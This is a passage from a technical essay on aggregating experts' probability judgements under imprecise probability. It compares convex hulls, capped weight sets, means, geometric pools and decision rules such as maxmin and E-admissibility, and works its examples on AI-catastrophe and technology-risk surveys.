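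Kyburg and Pittarelli credit the simplest version of this objection to Jeffrey (1987), in *Indefinite Probability Judgment*, a reply to Levi. If someone believes only that two propositions are irrelevant to each other, the set of probability functions that fit her belief is not convex. Kyburg and Pittarelli show that the same is true of conditional independence, where two variables are unrelated once the value of a third is fixed. In their example, an equal mixture of two functions that satisfy conditional independence gives one combination of values a probability of 6.67%, but conditional independence requires 6.25%. The gap is small, but analysts rely on conditional independence to break large models into manageable parts.

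How much this matters depends on why the events are independent under each expert's probabilities. Sometimes the independence is an accident of the figures, and Kyburg and Pittarelli accept that losing it is then not a fault in the pooling method. But experts often judge first, from what they know about causes, that two events are unrelated, and then use that judgement to work out the rest of their probabilities. In that case they agree on independence, and Levi's own idea of common ground seems to require the group to keep it. The objection does not apply to a survey that asks about a single event, because such a survey collects no judgements of independence.

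### Either one value or the other

A second kind of example does apply to single events. Suppose a workshop makes only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone holding one of these coins doesn't know which kind it is. The hull of the two possibilities includes 65%, although she is certain the coin does not have that bias.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* gives the example of a die whose maker has shifted 1/12 of probability from "2" to "1", or from "1" to "2", and left the other faces alone. The chance of a "1" is therefore either 3/12 or 1/12. The equal mixture gives every face 1/6, which describes a fair die, although everybody knows this die is loaded. Imprecision in manufacture would widen the two possible values into narrow bands, but 1/6 would still lie in the gap between them.

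Kyburg and Pittarelli concede that any number between the extremes gives reasonable odds for a single bet. They object that in the long run a bettor will break even only at one of the two extremes. That is true, but she doesn't know which one. If she bets at 1/12 and the true chance is 3/12, her error is twice as large as it would have been at 1/6.

An equal mixture of the two kinds of coin expresses uncertainty about which kind the coin is, and doesn't have to amount to a belief in a 65% coin. The mixture gives two heads in two tosses a probability of 42.5%, slightly more than the 42.25% that a 65% coin would give, because a first head is weak evidence that the coin is the 70% kind. With more tosses the weights keep shifting, and her probability for the next head moves towards 60% or 70%.

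So the either-or examples are convincing if the set of priors is meant to list the possible values of a physical chance, but much weaker if it is meant to list degrees of belief that a reasonable person might hold. A panel's answers about an unprecedented catastrophe are normally degrees of belief, and they can't be checked against a long-run frequency if the event can happen only once.

### A bet against the mixture

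Kyburg and Pittarelli also try to show that using a mixture can cost money. Their argument is modelled on the Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money for anyone whose probabilities are incoherent. A mixture of coherent probability functions is itself coherent, so no Dutch book can be made against it, and they look instead for bets that lose money on average.

A bettor thinks that a coin's chance of heads, p, is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and that successive tosses are independent. She mixes the two end points equally and trades at the resulting prices.

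| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
| p = 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Equal mixture | 13% | 17% | 17% | 53% |

An opponent sells her a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads. He also buys from her, for $25.50, a ticket that pays him $150 on heads followed by tails. By her lights both prices are exactly fair. The opponent loses $112.50 on two heads, wins $137.50 on heads then tails, and loses $12.50 otherwise. His expected gain in dollars is

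150p − 250p² − 12.5 = 250(p − 0.1)(0.5 − p).

It is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and positive in between, peaking at $10 when p = 0.3. If they repeat the bets many times with a coin whose bias lies strictly between 0.1 and 0.5, the bettor will almost certainly lose.

The argument therefore depends on the values in between. If the range came from two experts, one certain of 0.1 and the other certain of 0.5, the opponent would expect to gain nothing whichever expert was right. There is an expected loss only if the coin might have a bias that neither expert reported, and a decision-maker who keeps only the reported probabilities has already excluded that possibility.

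Respecting independence does not protect the bettor either. Kyburg and Pittarelli note that if she had posted odds under which the tosses are independent, the opponent's expected gain relative to those odds would have been zero. But the same is true of the mixture, since bets at any coherent odds have zero expected gain when calculated from those odds. A better comparison lets p vary again. If she posts the odds for independent tosses with p = 0.3, which are 9% for two heads and 21% for heads then tails, the opponent reverses his trades. He buys the $100 ticket for $9 and sells her the $150 ticket for $31.50. His expected gain is 250(p − 0.3)², which is $10 at either end of the range and zero only if p is exactly 0.3.

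A mixture that covers the whole range would protect her. At a mixture's own prices, the opponent's expected gains at the different values of p, weighted as in the mixture, average to zero. If every value she thinks possible has some weight, he cannot gain at one without losing at another. The original bettor was vulnerable because she put all her weight on the two end points while believing that the truth might lie between them. This is a problem for Levi, who counts her mixture as permissible along with all the others, but it does not support a rule that bans mixtures.

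A cautious user of the hull would not make these trades. If she buys at her lowest valuation and sells at her highest, she will pay at most $1 for the first ticket and ask at least $37.50 for the second.

### Paying for irrelevant information

The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has a different argument that links independence to choice. He holds that when two events are independent, it is unreasonable to pay anything to use one of them to decide between bets on the other. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, illustrate the rule with a patient in a Brussels hospital who could have either of two treatments. Her doctor could pay a fee to learn the weather at the South Pole and let it determine the treatment. Under Seidenfeld's rule, the doctor should reject this option, however small the fee.

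Whether someone with a set of priors obeys Seidenfeld's rule depends on the criterion she uses to choose between acts. Levi's criterion, E-admissibility, allows any act that maximises expected utility for at least one probability function in the set. De Bock and de Cooman prove that, under this criterion, she obeys the rule exactly when the two events are independent under every function in her set. The convex hull of two experts' probabilities does not meet this condition if the experts disagree about the probabilities of both events.

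For example, suppose the decision-maker consults the two experts from the start of this section about a ticket that costs $21 and pays $100 after an AI catastrophe. The decision-maker can buy it, decline it, or pay a fee to learn whether there will be a pandemic and then buy only if there will be one. Under the equal mixture, buying immediately and declining both have an expected value of zero, while waiting for the news is worth $3.61 before the fee. Paying for the news is therefore E-admissible over the hull for any fee below $3.61. Yet neither expert would pay anything for it. The first values the ticket at $2 and would decline it, and the second values it at $40 and would buy it.

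This is the best argument against the mixtures for anyone who chooses by E-admissibility, but it does not apply to maxmin. A maxmin decision-maker would pay to let a fair coin choose her colour for a bet on Ellsberg's Urn I, because the toss improves her worst case, even though the toss is independent of the urn under every probability function in her set. She breaks Seidenfeld's rule whether or not her set includes the mixtures, so the rule gives her no reason to remove them.

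The rule also has surprisingly strong consequences. De Bock and de Cooman consider a coin toss in Ghent and the question of whether Seidenfeld will have pickled herring for breakfast. If someone treats the toss as irrelevant to the breakfast in Seidenfeld's sense, then given some background axioms, all her choices between bets on the breakfast must follow E-admissibility for some set of probability functions. They say that at least one of them is not entirely convinced by the rule. It is unclear why a person who cannot rank two treatments must be able to rank the weather-dependent option below one of them.

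### When values differ as well

So far the experts have disagreed only about probabilities. In 1989 Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane considered two people who maximise expected utility but differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. They proved that if the two agree that some outcome is better than some other, the only way to maximise expected utility while respecting every strict preference they share is to adopt one person's preferences outright.

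Averaging people's probabilities and utilities can favour an option that all of them reject. Suppose Clare and Dan sit on a committee deciding whether to fund a project that will deliver a vaccine if a certain hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for the best available outcome, Clare rates the vaccine at 0.2 and Dan rates it at 0.8. Clare thinks the hypothesis is 80% likely and Dan thinks it is 20% likely. The project therefore has an expected utility of 0.16 for each of them, so both would prefer a 20% chance of the best outcome, which is worth 0.2. If the committee averages their probabilities and their utilities, it gets 0.5 for each, values the project at 0.25, and funds it even though both members prefer the alternative.

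Other weights do not help. Let x be the compromise's probability for the hypothesis and y its utility for the vaccine. Clare and Dan both rank the project above any chance of the best outcome smaller than 16%, and below any larger one, so xy must equal 0.16. Now suppose they are offered a gamble on a fair coin. Heads gives the best outcome if the hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise, and tails gives the vaccine for certain. The gamble's value is (x + y)/2, which is 0.5 for both of them, so x + y must equal 1. The only solutions are x = 0.8 with y = 0.2, which are Clare's values, and x = 0.2 with y = 0.8, which are Dan's.

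The calculation assumes that the vaccine is worth the same to each of them whether or not the hypothesis is true. But utilities often depend on which hypothesis is true. Money, for example, would be worth much less after a catastrophe. The same three statisticians dropped the assumption in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) and found that a compromise then exists only under very restrictive conditions.

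The theorem counts against the idea that a weighted average is always a potential resolution of a conflict. No position between Clare's and Dan's respects what they agree on. The positions that do respect it are two separate points, so they don't form a convex set. A committee in their situation can keep both positions open, but it can't add the ones in between.

The theorem does not show that a panel's probabilities must stay unmixed. If everybody uses the same utilities, the expected utility of an act under a mixture is the weighted average of its expected utilities under the experts' probabilities. So if one act has higher expected utility than another for every expert, it also has higher expected utility under every mixture. The theorem applies when a group also tries to average its members' utilities, so it does not apply to a government department that takes probabilities from a panel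 and supplies its own utilities.

### Levi's replies and weaker kinds of independence

Levi knew about the clash between convexity and independence before Jeffrey wrote about it. According to *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, by the computer scientist Fabio Cozman, Levi discussed the clash in his 1980 book and had two answers to it.

One defence of the convex hull is that adding mixtures does not change the range of an act's expected utility. The probability of a double catastrophe runs from 0.04% to 16% whether the set contains only the two experts' functions or their whole hull. Adding mixtures also does not change how a person ranks two acts if she prefers one only when it is better under every function. Cozman considers this defence for this same case, where experts agree that events are independent but disagree about their probabilities, and rejects it. Kyburg and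 Pittarelli found, using an example with three acts, that the defence fails when there are more than two acts to choose from.

Levi's other answer is to require only irrelevance across the whole set, which the hull preserves. After news of a pandemic, for example, the interval for an AI catastrophe still runs from 2% to 40%. Someone who acts only on the ends of the interval needs no stronger form of independence.

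Cozman compares about a dozen definitions of independence for sets of probability functions. The strictest requires independence under every function in the set, so the set can be convex only in special cases. A weaker definition, strong independence, requires only that the set be the convex hull of functions under which the events are independent. The hull of a panel's probabilities meets this definition whenever all the members regard the two events as independent. Cozman finds strong independence the hardest definition to justify, because it starts from a condition on every function and then adds functions that violate it.

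Strong independence can also hold when one event reveals everything about the other. Suppose one expert is certain that a pandemic and an AI catastrophe will both happen, and another is certain that neither will. Under each expert's function, the probability of both events is the product of their separate probabilities, so the hull has strong independence. Its interval for an AI catastrophe is vacuous, running from 0 to 1. Then a pandemic occurs. The second expert's function gave the pandemic a probability of 0, so Bayes' rule can't update it. Every other function in the hull now gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 1.

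Irrelevance of Levi's kind avoids that result if one defines probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, but it has its own weaknesses. Suppose someone considers two coins, each with a chance of heads between 40% and 50%, and starts with the largest set of probability functions for which neither coin is relevant to the other. She then learns that the second coin's chance of heads is exactly 4/9 and discards every function that disagrees. One of the functions she keeps gives the second coin a 4/9 chance of heads overall but only 2/5 if the first coin lands tails, so a fact about one coin has made the coins relevant to each other. Cozman suggests that she could avoid this by rebuilding the set from the start, imposing both the new fact and the judgement of independence.

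This kind of irrelevance also causes problems in chains of events. In an ordinary model where each stage depends only on the one before it, knowing the third stage makes the first two irrelevant to the fourth. With sets of probabilities and Levi's definition, that inference can fail. An analyst would then lose one of the main tools for dividing a long causal chain into steps and treating each separately.

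Defenders of convexity could long argue that sets without the mixtures had no basis in behaviour. Two sets with the same corners give the same preferences between any pair of acts, so paired choices could not reveal whether somebody's set included the mixtures. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane answered this by studying which options a person rejects from a larger menu. One of their axioms is that adding options to a menu can never make a rejected option acceptable. They proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms chooses by E-admissibility for some set of probabilities and utilities, which need not be convex. As De Bock and de Cooman point out, rejecting an option means only that at least one of the others is better. A list of paired preferences cannot express this, so menus can reveal more than pairs. Cozman describes a menu of five bets that can test whether a person treats two events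 as independent under every probability function she considers.

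## The case for a narrower set or a single number

The hull does not depend on how many experts hold each view. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, imagine an investor whose business will fail if the world warms by three or four degrees. If nine experts put the probability of that warming at 40% and one puts it at 10%, the hull runs from 10% to 40%. The hull is the same if nine experts say 10% and one says 40%, although the second panel is much more reassuring.

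They suggest that the investor keep only some of the mixtures, by limiting the weights she puts on the experts. If she never gives one expert more than 40% of the weight, her interval is 28% to 40% for the first panel and 10% to 22% for the second.

### A set of weights

The theorem of Crès and colleagues also covers experts who have sets of priors of their own. Expert i has a set Cᵢ and values an act f at Vᵢ(f), its lowest expected utility over that set. The decision-maker uses maxmin too, and everyone has the same utility function. She chooses a closed, convex set of weights W, and her set of priors is

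C₀ = { w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ : w in W and each Pᵢ in Cᵢ }.

Her value for an act is then

V₀(f) = min [ w₁V₁(f) + … + wₙVₙ(f) ], taken over all w in W.

The two formulas are equivalent because, for any fixed weights, an act's expected utility under the mixture is lowest when each expert contributes the worst prior for that act from their own set. The decision-maker can therefore ask each expert what the act is worth and apply the weights to their answers, without knowing their probabilities.

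If the experts have single probabilities and W contains just one weighting, C₀ is a linear pool. If W contains every weighting, C₀ is the hull. Enlarging the set can lower an act's worst case but never raise it, so the hull is the most cautious of these sets.

Each weight can be read as the probability that its expert is the one who is right. The decision-maker doesn't know these probabilities, so she applies maxmin to them too. Crès and colleagues say the set of weights, W, can reflect both what she knows about the experts and how much she dislikes uncertainty, so two people with the same information may choose different sets.

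They prove that her choices fit these formulas exactly when she satisfies a condition they call Expert Uncertainty Aversion. If every expert values an act at least as highly as a certain weighted average of their values for other acts, she must do so too:

if Vᵢ(f) ≥ a₁Vᵢ(f₁) + … + aₖVᵢ(fₖ) for every expert i, then V₀(f) ≥ a₁V₀(f₁) + … + aₖV₀(fₖ).

When there is only one other act, g, this is ordinary unanimity, which requires her to rank f at least as high as g if all the experts do.

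Ordinary unanimity, which requires a decision-maker to respect every preference the experts share, is too weak when the experts have sets of priors. Suppose one expert thinks the probability of a catastrophe is at least 50%, and another thinks it is at most 50%. A decision-maker could satisfy unanimity by adopting 50%, the only probability they both allow, but she would then be certain of the probability even though neither expert is.

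The stronger condition rules this out. A ticket that pays 1 if the catastrophe happens is worth 0.5 to the first expert and 0 to the second. A ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't happen is worth 0 to the first and 0.5 to the second. Each expert values the two tickets at 0.25 on average, so both consider a sure payment of 0.25 at least as good as that average. The decision-maker disagrees because she values each ticket at 0.5.

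When each expert gives a single probability, ordinary unanimity is enough to keep the decision-maker's set of priors inside the hull. If her set contained a prior outside the hull, there would be some bet that every expert thought worth its price and she did not. No such bet exists if her set contains only mixtures of the experts' probabilities, so unanimity allows her to use any closed, convex part of the hull, however small.

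### How far unanimity settles the size of the set

In *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, Hill (2012) reaches the same formulas without the stronger condition. He looks for a rule that works for any opinions the experts might have, whereas Crès and colleagues consider one panel with one collection of opinions. He also requires the decision-maker's value for an act to depend only on the experts' values for that act. With at least three states of the world, a rule satisfies this requirement and ordinary unanimity exactly when it uses one fixed set of weights for all panels, and that set is unique.

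With two states, other rules satisfy both conditions. In Hill's example, an act's value is halfway between the lowest and highest values the experts give it. If each expert has a single probability, this is the same as using the midpoint of their range, which is 45.05% for a panel that answers 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. No fixed set of weights gives the midpoint for every panel, because the weight must go to whichever experts gave the lowest and highest answers. A survey question about whether one catastrophe will happen has only two states, so Hill's argument applies to it only if the same rule must also handle questions with more than two states.

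In *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) assume that each individual has a single probability function and their own utility function, while society uses maxmin. Two unanimity conditions hold exactly when society's utility is a weighted average of the individuals' utilities and its set of priors contains only weighted averages of their priors. Society then "does not add ambiguity beyond disagreement on beliefs".

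Alon and Gayer also consider a society that does not rule out any individual's belief. A maxmin set is convex, so a society that keeps every individual's prior must also keep all mixtures of those priors, which gives the hull. Anyone who wants a narrower set must accept that the decision-maker may rule out a probability that one of her experts believes.

These results limit how large the set can be, while Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, look for a lower limit by taking account of people who decline to judge. Their principle is that if nobody is prepared to say that one policy is at least as good as another, society shouldn't say so either. They apply it only where people have the same tastes about the possible outcomes, because people with opposite tastes might decline for opposite reasons.

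In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0. The reform is worth 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, so it is better if the good state is more than 70% likely. One politician puts that probability between 60% and 80%, and the other puts it between 20% and 30%. Neither will say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. The hull runs from 20% to 80%, and a society that picked only 80% from it would favour the reform.

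Kurata and Nakamura prove that society avoids such results only if, whichever prior we take from each person's set, society's set contains at least one mixture of them. If the politicians contribute 60% and 30%, society's set must include a probability from 30% to 60%. Any single number in that range also works for every other combination of their priors, so society could use one number here. If both politicians instead had the range from 20% to 80%, society would have to keep the whole range, because they could both contribute the same prior, whatever it was, and the only mixture would then be that prior.

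When each expert gives only one probability, there is only one combination to test, and any mixture passes. The hull passes, and so does an equal-weighted average or even a single expert's 90%, so the width of the set has to come from a judgement about the experts.

### Five answers and five methods

The panel of five shows how much depends on that judgement. With a cap of 40% on any expert's weight, the lowest mixture gives 40% of the weight to the answer of 0.1%, 40% to the answer of 1% and the remaining 20% to the answer of 5%. The result is 1.44%. The highest mixture works down from the top in the same way:

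0.4 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 45%.

The mean (23.2%), the median, or middle answer (5%), and the geometric mean of odds (about 6.1%) are also common choices for a single number. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability gives the 6.1%. For a yes-or-no question, this is the geometric pool with equal weights.

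The table applies each method to two safeguards that would each halve the probability of catastrophe. The one from the first section costs 20% of the loss from a catastrophe, so it is worth buying if the probability is above 40%. The other costs 5% of the loss and is worth buying if the probability is above 10%.

| Method | Result | Safeguard costing 20% | Safeguard costing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
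| Hull, with maxmin | 0.1% to 90% | Buy | Buy |
| Weights capped at 40%, with maxmin | 1.44% to 45% | Buy | Buy |
| Mean | 23.2% | Decline | Buy |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | Decline | Decline |
| Median | 5% | Decline | Decline |

The median works for one event but not for several. Suppose three experts divide their probabilities between three outcomes, and each outcome gets 60% from one expert, 30% from another and 10% from the third. All three medians are 30%, so they sum to 90% instead of 100%.

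### Acting on the centre of a set

A decision-maker can form a set of priors and then act on a point in the middle. Basili (2018), in *Aggregation of experts' opinions and conditional consensus opinion*, recommends this for rare events such as an asteroid impact or a flu pandemic. Each expert gives a lower and an upper probability for every outcome. The decision-maker finds all the priors that fit everyone's limits and uses the Steiner point of that set, a weighted average of its corners in which sharper corners get more weight. For a single event, the Steiner point is the midpoint of the interval. If one expert says 1% to 10% and another says 5% to 20%, their ranges overlap from 5% to 10%, and the Steiner point is 7.5%.

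Basili argues for using the overlap because competent experts' ranges should all contain the true probability. If the ranges don't overlap, he would ask the experts to revise them. The panel of five would have to do this, since five different numbers have no overlap. Crès and colleagues object that even when the ranges do overlap, the result can be far more precise than any expert's opinion. For example, two experts whose ranges meet only at 50% would produce a consensus of exactly 50%.

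The Steiner point of the hull does not require an overlap, but it depends only on the lowest and highest answers. For the panel of five, it is 45.05%. The Steiner point of the capped set is 23.2%, the same as the mean. These two are equal for any five answers when the cap is 40%.

Another problem with the Steiner point is that it depends on whether it is taken before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a warning sign is four times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Updating every prior in the hull by Bayes' rule gives an interval from 0.4% to 97.3%, with a midpoint of 48.8%. Updating only the old midpoint gives 76.6%. Basili recognises the problem, and one remedy he describes is to update the whole set and then recalculate its Steiner point.

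### Accuracy

A common argument for the mean is that averages are accurate. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate it with three people at a fair who guess that a marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, when its true weight is 91. Their squared errors average 31.3, but the squared error of their mean guess is 21.8. The squared error of the mean always equals the average squared error minus the variance of the guesses, so it is lower than the average squared error whenever the guesses differ.

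The same holds for probabilities, if an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. For the panel of five, the squared error of the mean is about 0.117 lower than the experts' average squared error, whether or not there is a catastrophe. But that average is what to expect from an expert picked at random, and particular experts can do better than the mean. If there is no catastrophe, the mean of 23.2% has a larger squared error than four of the five experts, because the one answer of 90% pulls it up. The argument is therefore useful to someone who has no idea which expert to trust, but much less useful to someone with good reason to trust some more than others.

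Elkin and Pettigrew also present the result that, on the standard measures of accuracy, if a group adopts a probability function that is not a weighted average of its members' functions, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. No such alternative exists if the group adopts a weighted average. This counts against geometric pools when there are more than two outcomes. In the earlier example of two forecasters who both gave "no rain" 50%, the geometric pool gave it 51.5%, whereas any weighted average would give it 50%.

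But the hull is exactly the set of these weighted averages. The result therefore rules out everything outside the hull and gives no reason to prefer one weighted average to another, or to prefer a single one to the whole set. Elkin and Pettigrew note that nobody yet has a satisfactory measure of accuracy for sets of probabilities, so we cannot directly compare the accuracy of the hull with that of the mean.

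They also describe a difficulty for anyone who wants to adopt the mean as her own opinion. Suppose she would accept either of two experts' probabilities if she heard only that one, and would accept the average if she heard both. No prior allows her to do this by Bayes' rule unless she is certain that the experts will agree. Call their answers X and Y. If she has heard only X, she must expect Y to equal X on average, and if she has heard only Y, she must expect X to equal Y on average. The expected values of XY, X² and Y² are then all equal, so the expected value of (X − Y)² is zero and X and Y never differ.

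Averages of diverse opinions also tend to be too close to 50%, according to researchers who recommend pushing them towards 0 or 1. For the panel of five, that would mean a figure below the mean of 23.2%. The geometric mean of odds gives a much lower figure, 6.1%, but is sensitive to very small answers. If the lowest expert had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric figure would fall to 2.5%, while the mean would hardly change.

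### Clear choices and updating

A policymaker with a single probability can rank every pair of acts, but one with a set of priors may not be able to, depending on her decision rule. If she acts only on what *Robust Social Planning* (2025) calls an unambiguous preference, which must hold under every prior, then neither the hull of five nor the capped set gives her a preference about either safeguard. Kurata and Nakamura accept that a society sometimes needs a complete ranking, and they suggest using a single probability when their test allows it or adding a rule such as maxmin. The need for clear choices is therefore a reason not to require agreement across the whole set, but maxmin meets that need without a single number.

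A decision-maker who adopts one number as her own prior can also update it by Bayes' rule without consulting the panel again. If she does consult the panel again, the mean depends on the order of pooling and updating, as it did for Ann and Ben. Suppose the same warning sign appears and the experts agree on its strength. Updating the mean of 23.2% gives 54.7%, but if the experts update first, the mean of their new answers is 33.8%. She would buy the safeguard that costs 20% if she used the first figure, but decline it if she used the second. The main attraction of geometric pools is that they avoid this problem. The geometric mean of odds gives 20.7% in either order, because multiplying every expert's odds by four also multiplies their geometric mean by four.

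The order of forming the set and updating makes no difference to the hull either, but it does to a capped set. The capped set's upper end is 76.6% if the decision-maker forms the set and then updates every prior in it, and 62.4% if the experts update first and she then applies the cap. The results differ because updating a mixture shifts weight towards the expert who said 90%, which can push that expert's weight above the cap. Narrowing the set therefore loses one of the hull's formal advantages over the mean.

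### Defending the weights

The usual objection to a single number is Elkin's point that an average hides disagreement. Publishing the individual answers next to the mean would reveal the disagreement, but a decision based on the mean would still ignore it. Someone who cares only about expected loss will think ignoring it is correct, but someone averse to ambiguity will not.

A capped set does reflect the spread, but the cap needs a justification. For caps between a third and a half, the upper end of the panel's interval is 5% plus 100 percentage points times the cap, so it reaches 40% when the cap is 35%. A maxmin decision-maker therefore buys the more expensive safeguard if her cap is above 35% and declines it if her cap is below. The theorems don't determine which cap she should choose. At 20%, the lowest cap possible with five experts, only equal weights remain, so the set contains only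 the panel's mean.

The meaning of a cap also depends on the panel's size. A 40% cap is twice an equal share on a panel of five experts and forty times an equal share on a panel of a hundred. On the larger panel, the three highest answers alone would determine the upper end. Defining the cap as a multiple of an equal share would remove this dependence on panel size, though she would still have to choose the multiple.

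Hill describes a less abrupt alternative. Instead of allowing some weightings and forbidding others, the decision-maker gives each weighting a penalty e(w), which is larger the less plausible she finds it:

V₀(f) = min [ w₁V₁(f) + … + wₙVₙ(f) + e(w) ], taken over all possible weightings.

A weighting that gives nearly all the weight to one expert then affects the decision-maker's choice only if it makes an act look bad enough to outweigh the penalty on that weighting. A strict set of weights is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. The decision-maker no longer needs a sharp cut-off at 35% or 40%, but she has to specify how implausible every weighting is, which is harder than choosing a cap.

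## When the added mixtures change a decision

Capping the experts' weights can change a maxmin decision because it removes the most extreme reports from the set. Removing only the mixtures cannot change the decision, because an act's expected utility under a mixture is a weighted average of its expected utilities under the reports, so it is never below the lowest of them. Each act therefore has the same worst case, at one of the reports, with or without the mixtures.

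Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, uses this fact to calculate a hull's maxmin values from the reports alone. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) proves a similar result for people who act in stages and guard against the worst case at each stage. Alpha-maxmin also gives the same answer for the reports and their hull, because an act's best case over the hull, like its worst, occurs at one of the reports.

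### Rules that compare acts in other ways

The statistician Peter Walley favoured maximality, a rule that rejects an act only if some other act has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Mixtures preserve every preference that all the experts share, so adding mixtures doesn't change which acts maximality rejects. The same is true of interval dominance, a more permissive rule that rejects an act only if its highest expected utility is below another act's lowest.

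An act's regret under a given probability is the best available expected utility minus its own, and minimax regret picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. Each act's largest regret always occurs at one of the experts' reports. As weight moves from one expert to another, each act's expected utility changes along a straight line. The best available expected utility is the highest of these lines at each point, so it can only bend upwards. Its gap from any one line is therefore greatest at an end, where one expert has all the weight.

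E-admissibility is different. It accepts an act that is best under at least one probability, and a mixture can favour an act that no expert thinks is best. This can happen only with three or more acts. If there are just two and a mixture favours the first, at least one expert must favour it as well. The mixtures therefore make no difference to a plain choice between buying a safeguard and doing nothing, under any of these rules. (As De Bock and de Cooman point out, Levi proposed E-admissibility only for convex sets, so applying it to the bare reports extends his rule.)

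### Proceed, halt or hedge

Suppose two experts put the probability that a new technology is dangerous at 10% and 90%. A government can proceed, halt, or hedge, perhaps by allowing a small trial. Proceeding has a utility of 10 if the technology is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. Halting has the reverse, and hedging has a utility of 6 either way. The table gives the expected utility of each act at several probabilities of danger.

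| | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Halt | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Hedge | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best available | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |

The first expert would proceed and the second would halt. Both rank hedging second, so it is not E-admissible if the set contains only their two reports. Hedging is the best act at any probability from 40% to 60%, so it becomes E-admissible once the set includes the mixtures. It is the maxmin choice with either set, because its worst case is 6 and the worst case of each of the other acts is 1.

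| Rule | Reports only | Hull |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Hedge | Hedge |
| Alpha-maxmin with α = 0.75 | Hedge | Hedge |
| Minimax regret | Hedge | Hedge |
| Maximality | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| Interval dominance | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| E-admissibility | Proceed or halt | Any of the three |
| E-admissibility, then security | Proceed or halt | Hedge |

The last row is closest to Levi's own theory. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Levi treated E-admissibility as a first test, to be followed by others such as security, which favours the act with the best worst case. Adding the mixtures lets hedging pass the first test, and hedging then wins on security. With the reports alone, hedging fails the first test and the other two acts tie on security, so there is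 no definite choice.

Someone who applies E-admissibility to the bare reports also chooses in a curious way. She would accept hedging if the only alternative were to proceed, because the second expert prefers hedging, or if the only alternative were to halt, because the first expert does. Yet she rejects hedging when all three acts are available. Her choice from all three shows that she has left out the mixtures, as in the menus that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane studied.

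Rejecting the hedge is hard to defend if the government thinks one expert is right but doesn't know which. Hedging is the best act for anyone who gives each expert at least a 37.5% chance of being right. The government could rule out hedging only by refusing to weigh the experts against each other, or by being fairly confident in one of them.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the rules on a larger menu of six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Interval dominance permits five of the bets, maximality four and E-admissibility three. If the set contained only 28% and 70%, the first two lists would stay the same, but E-admissibility would permit only two bets. Maxmin selects a sure payment of 2.35 with either set, although that payment is not the best option at any probability in the interval. That result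 depends on whether the chooser can randomise, as explained below.

### The least favourable probability

The bottom row of the table of expected utilities gives the government's expected utility from the best act at each probability. As the probability of danger rises, this value falls in a straight line from 9 to 6 at 40%, stays at 6 until 60%, and then climbs back to 9. Every probability from 40% to 60% is least favourable, because the value is lowest there. Hedging, the maxmin act, is the best act at all of these probabilities.

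To see why, write U(P) for the best available expected utility under P, and P* for a probability function in the set at which U is lowest. For any act f,

min EU_P(f) ≤ EU_P*(f) ≤ U(P*), with the minimum taken over all P in the set.

The first step holds because P* is in the set, and the second because no act can do better than the best one. So no act has a worst case above U(P*). If the maxmin act's worst case equals U(P*), both inequalities become equalities, and the maxmin act must be a best act under P*. In the example, the maxmin act's worst case and U(P*) are both 6.

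No expert reported a probability between 40% and 60%. If the set contains only the two reports, the lowest value of U is 9, and no act guarantees 9. A maxmin decision-maker who excludes the mixtures still hedges, but none of the probabilities she accepts makes hedging the best act. If she includes the mixtures, she can justify hedging as the best act for someone who thinks the technology is 50% likely to be dangerous. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* equates the least favourable probability with the maximum-entropy one, where a probability's entropy is the lowest expected loss any act can achieve under it.

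The least favourable probability can also be one that an expert reported. When the panel of five considers the safeguard that costs 20%, the best available expected utility keeps falling as the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 90%, so the least favourable probability is 90%. The fifth expert, who reported 90%, can therefore influence the decision.

### Choosing by lottery

Suppose hedging is worth only 4. It is still the maxmin choice among the three acts, but it is no longer the best act at any probability. The best available expected utility is now lowest at 50%, where proceeding and halting are both worth 5. Schervish and colleagues give a similar example, with payoffs of 1, 0 and a sure 0.4, and probabilities from 25% to 75%. Maxmin chooses the sure payment, but E-admissibility rejects it even though the set is convex.

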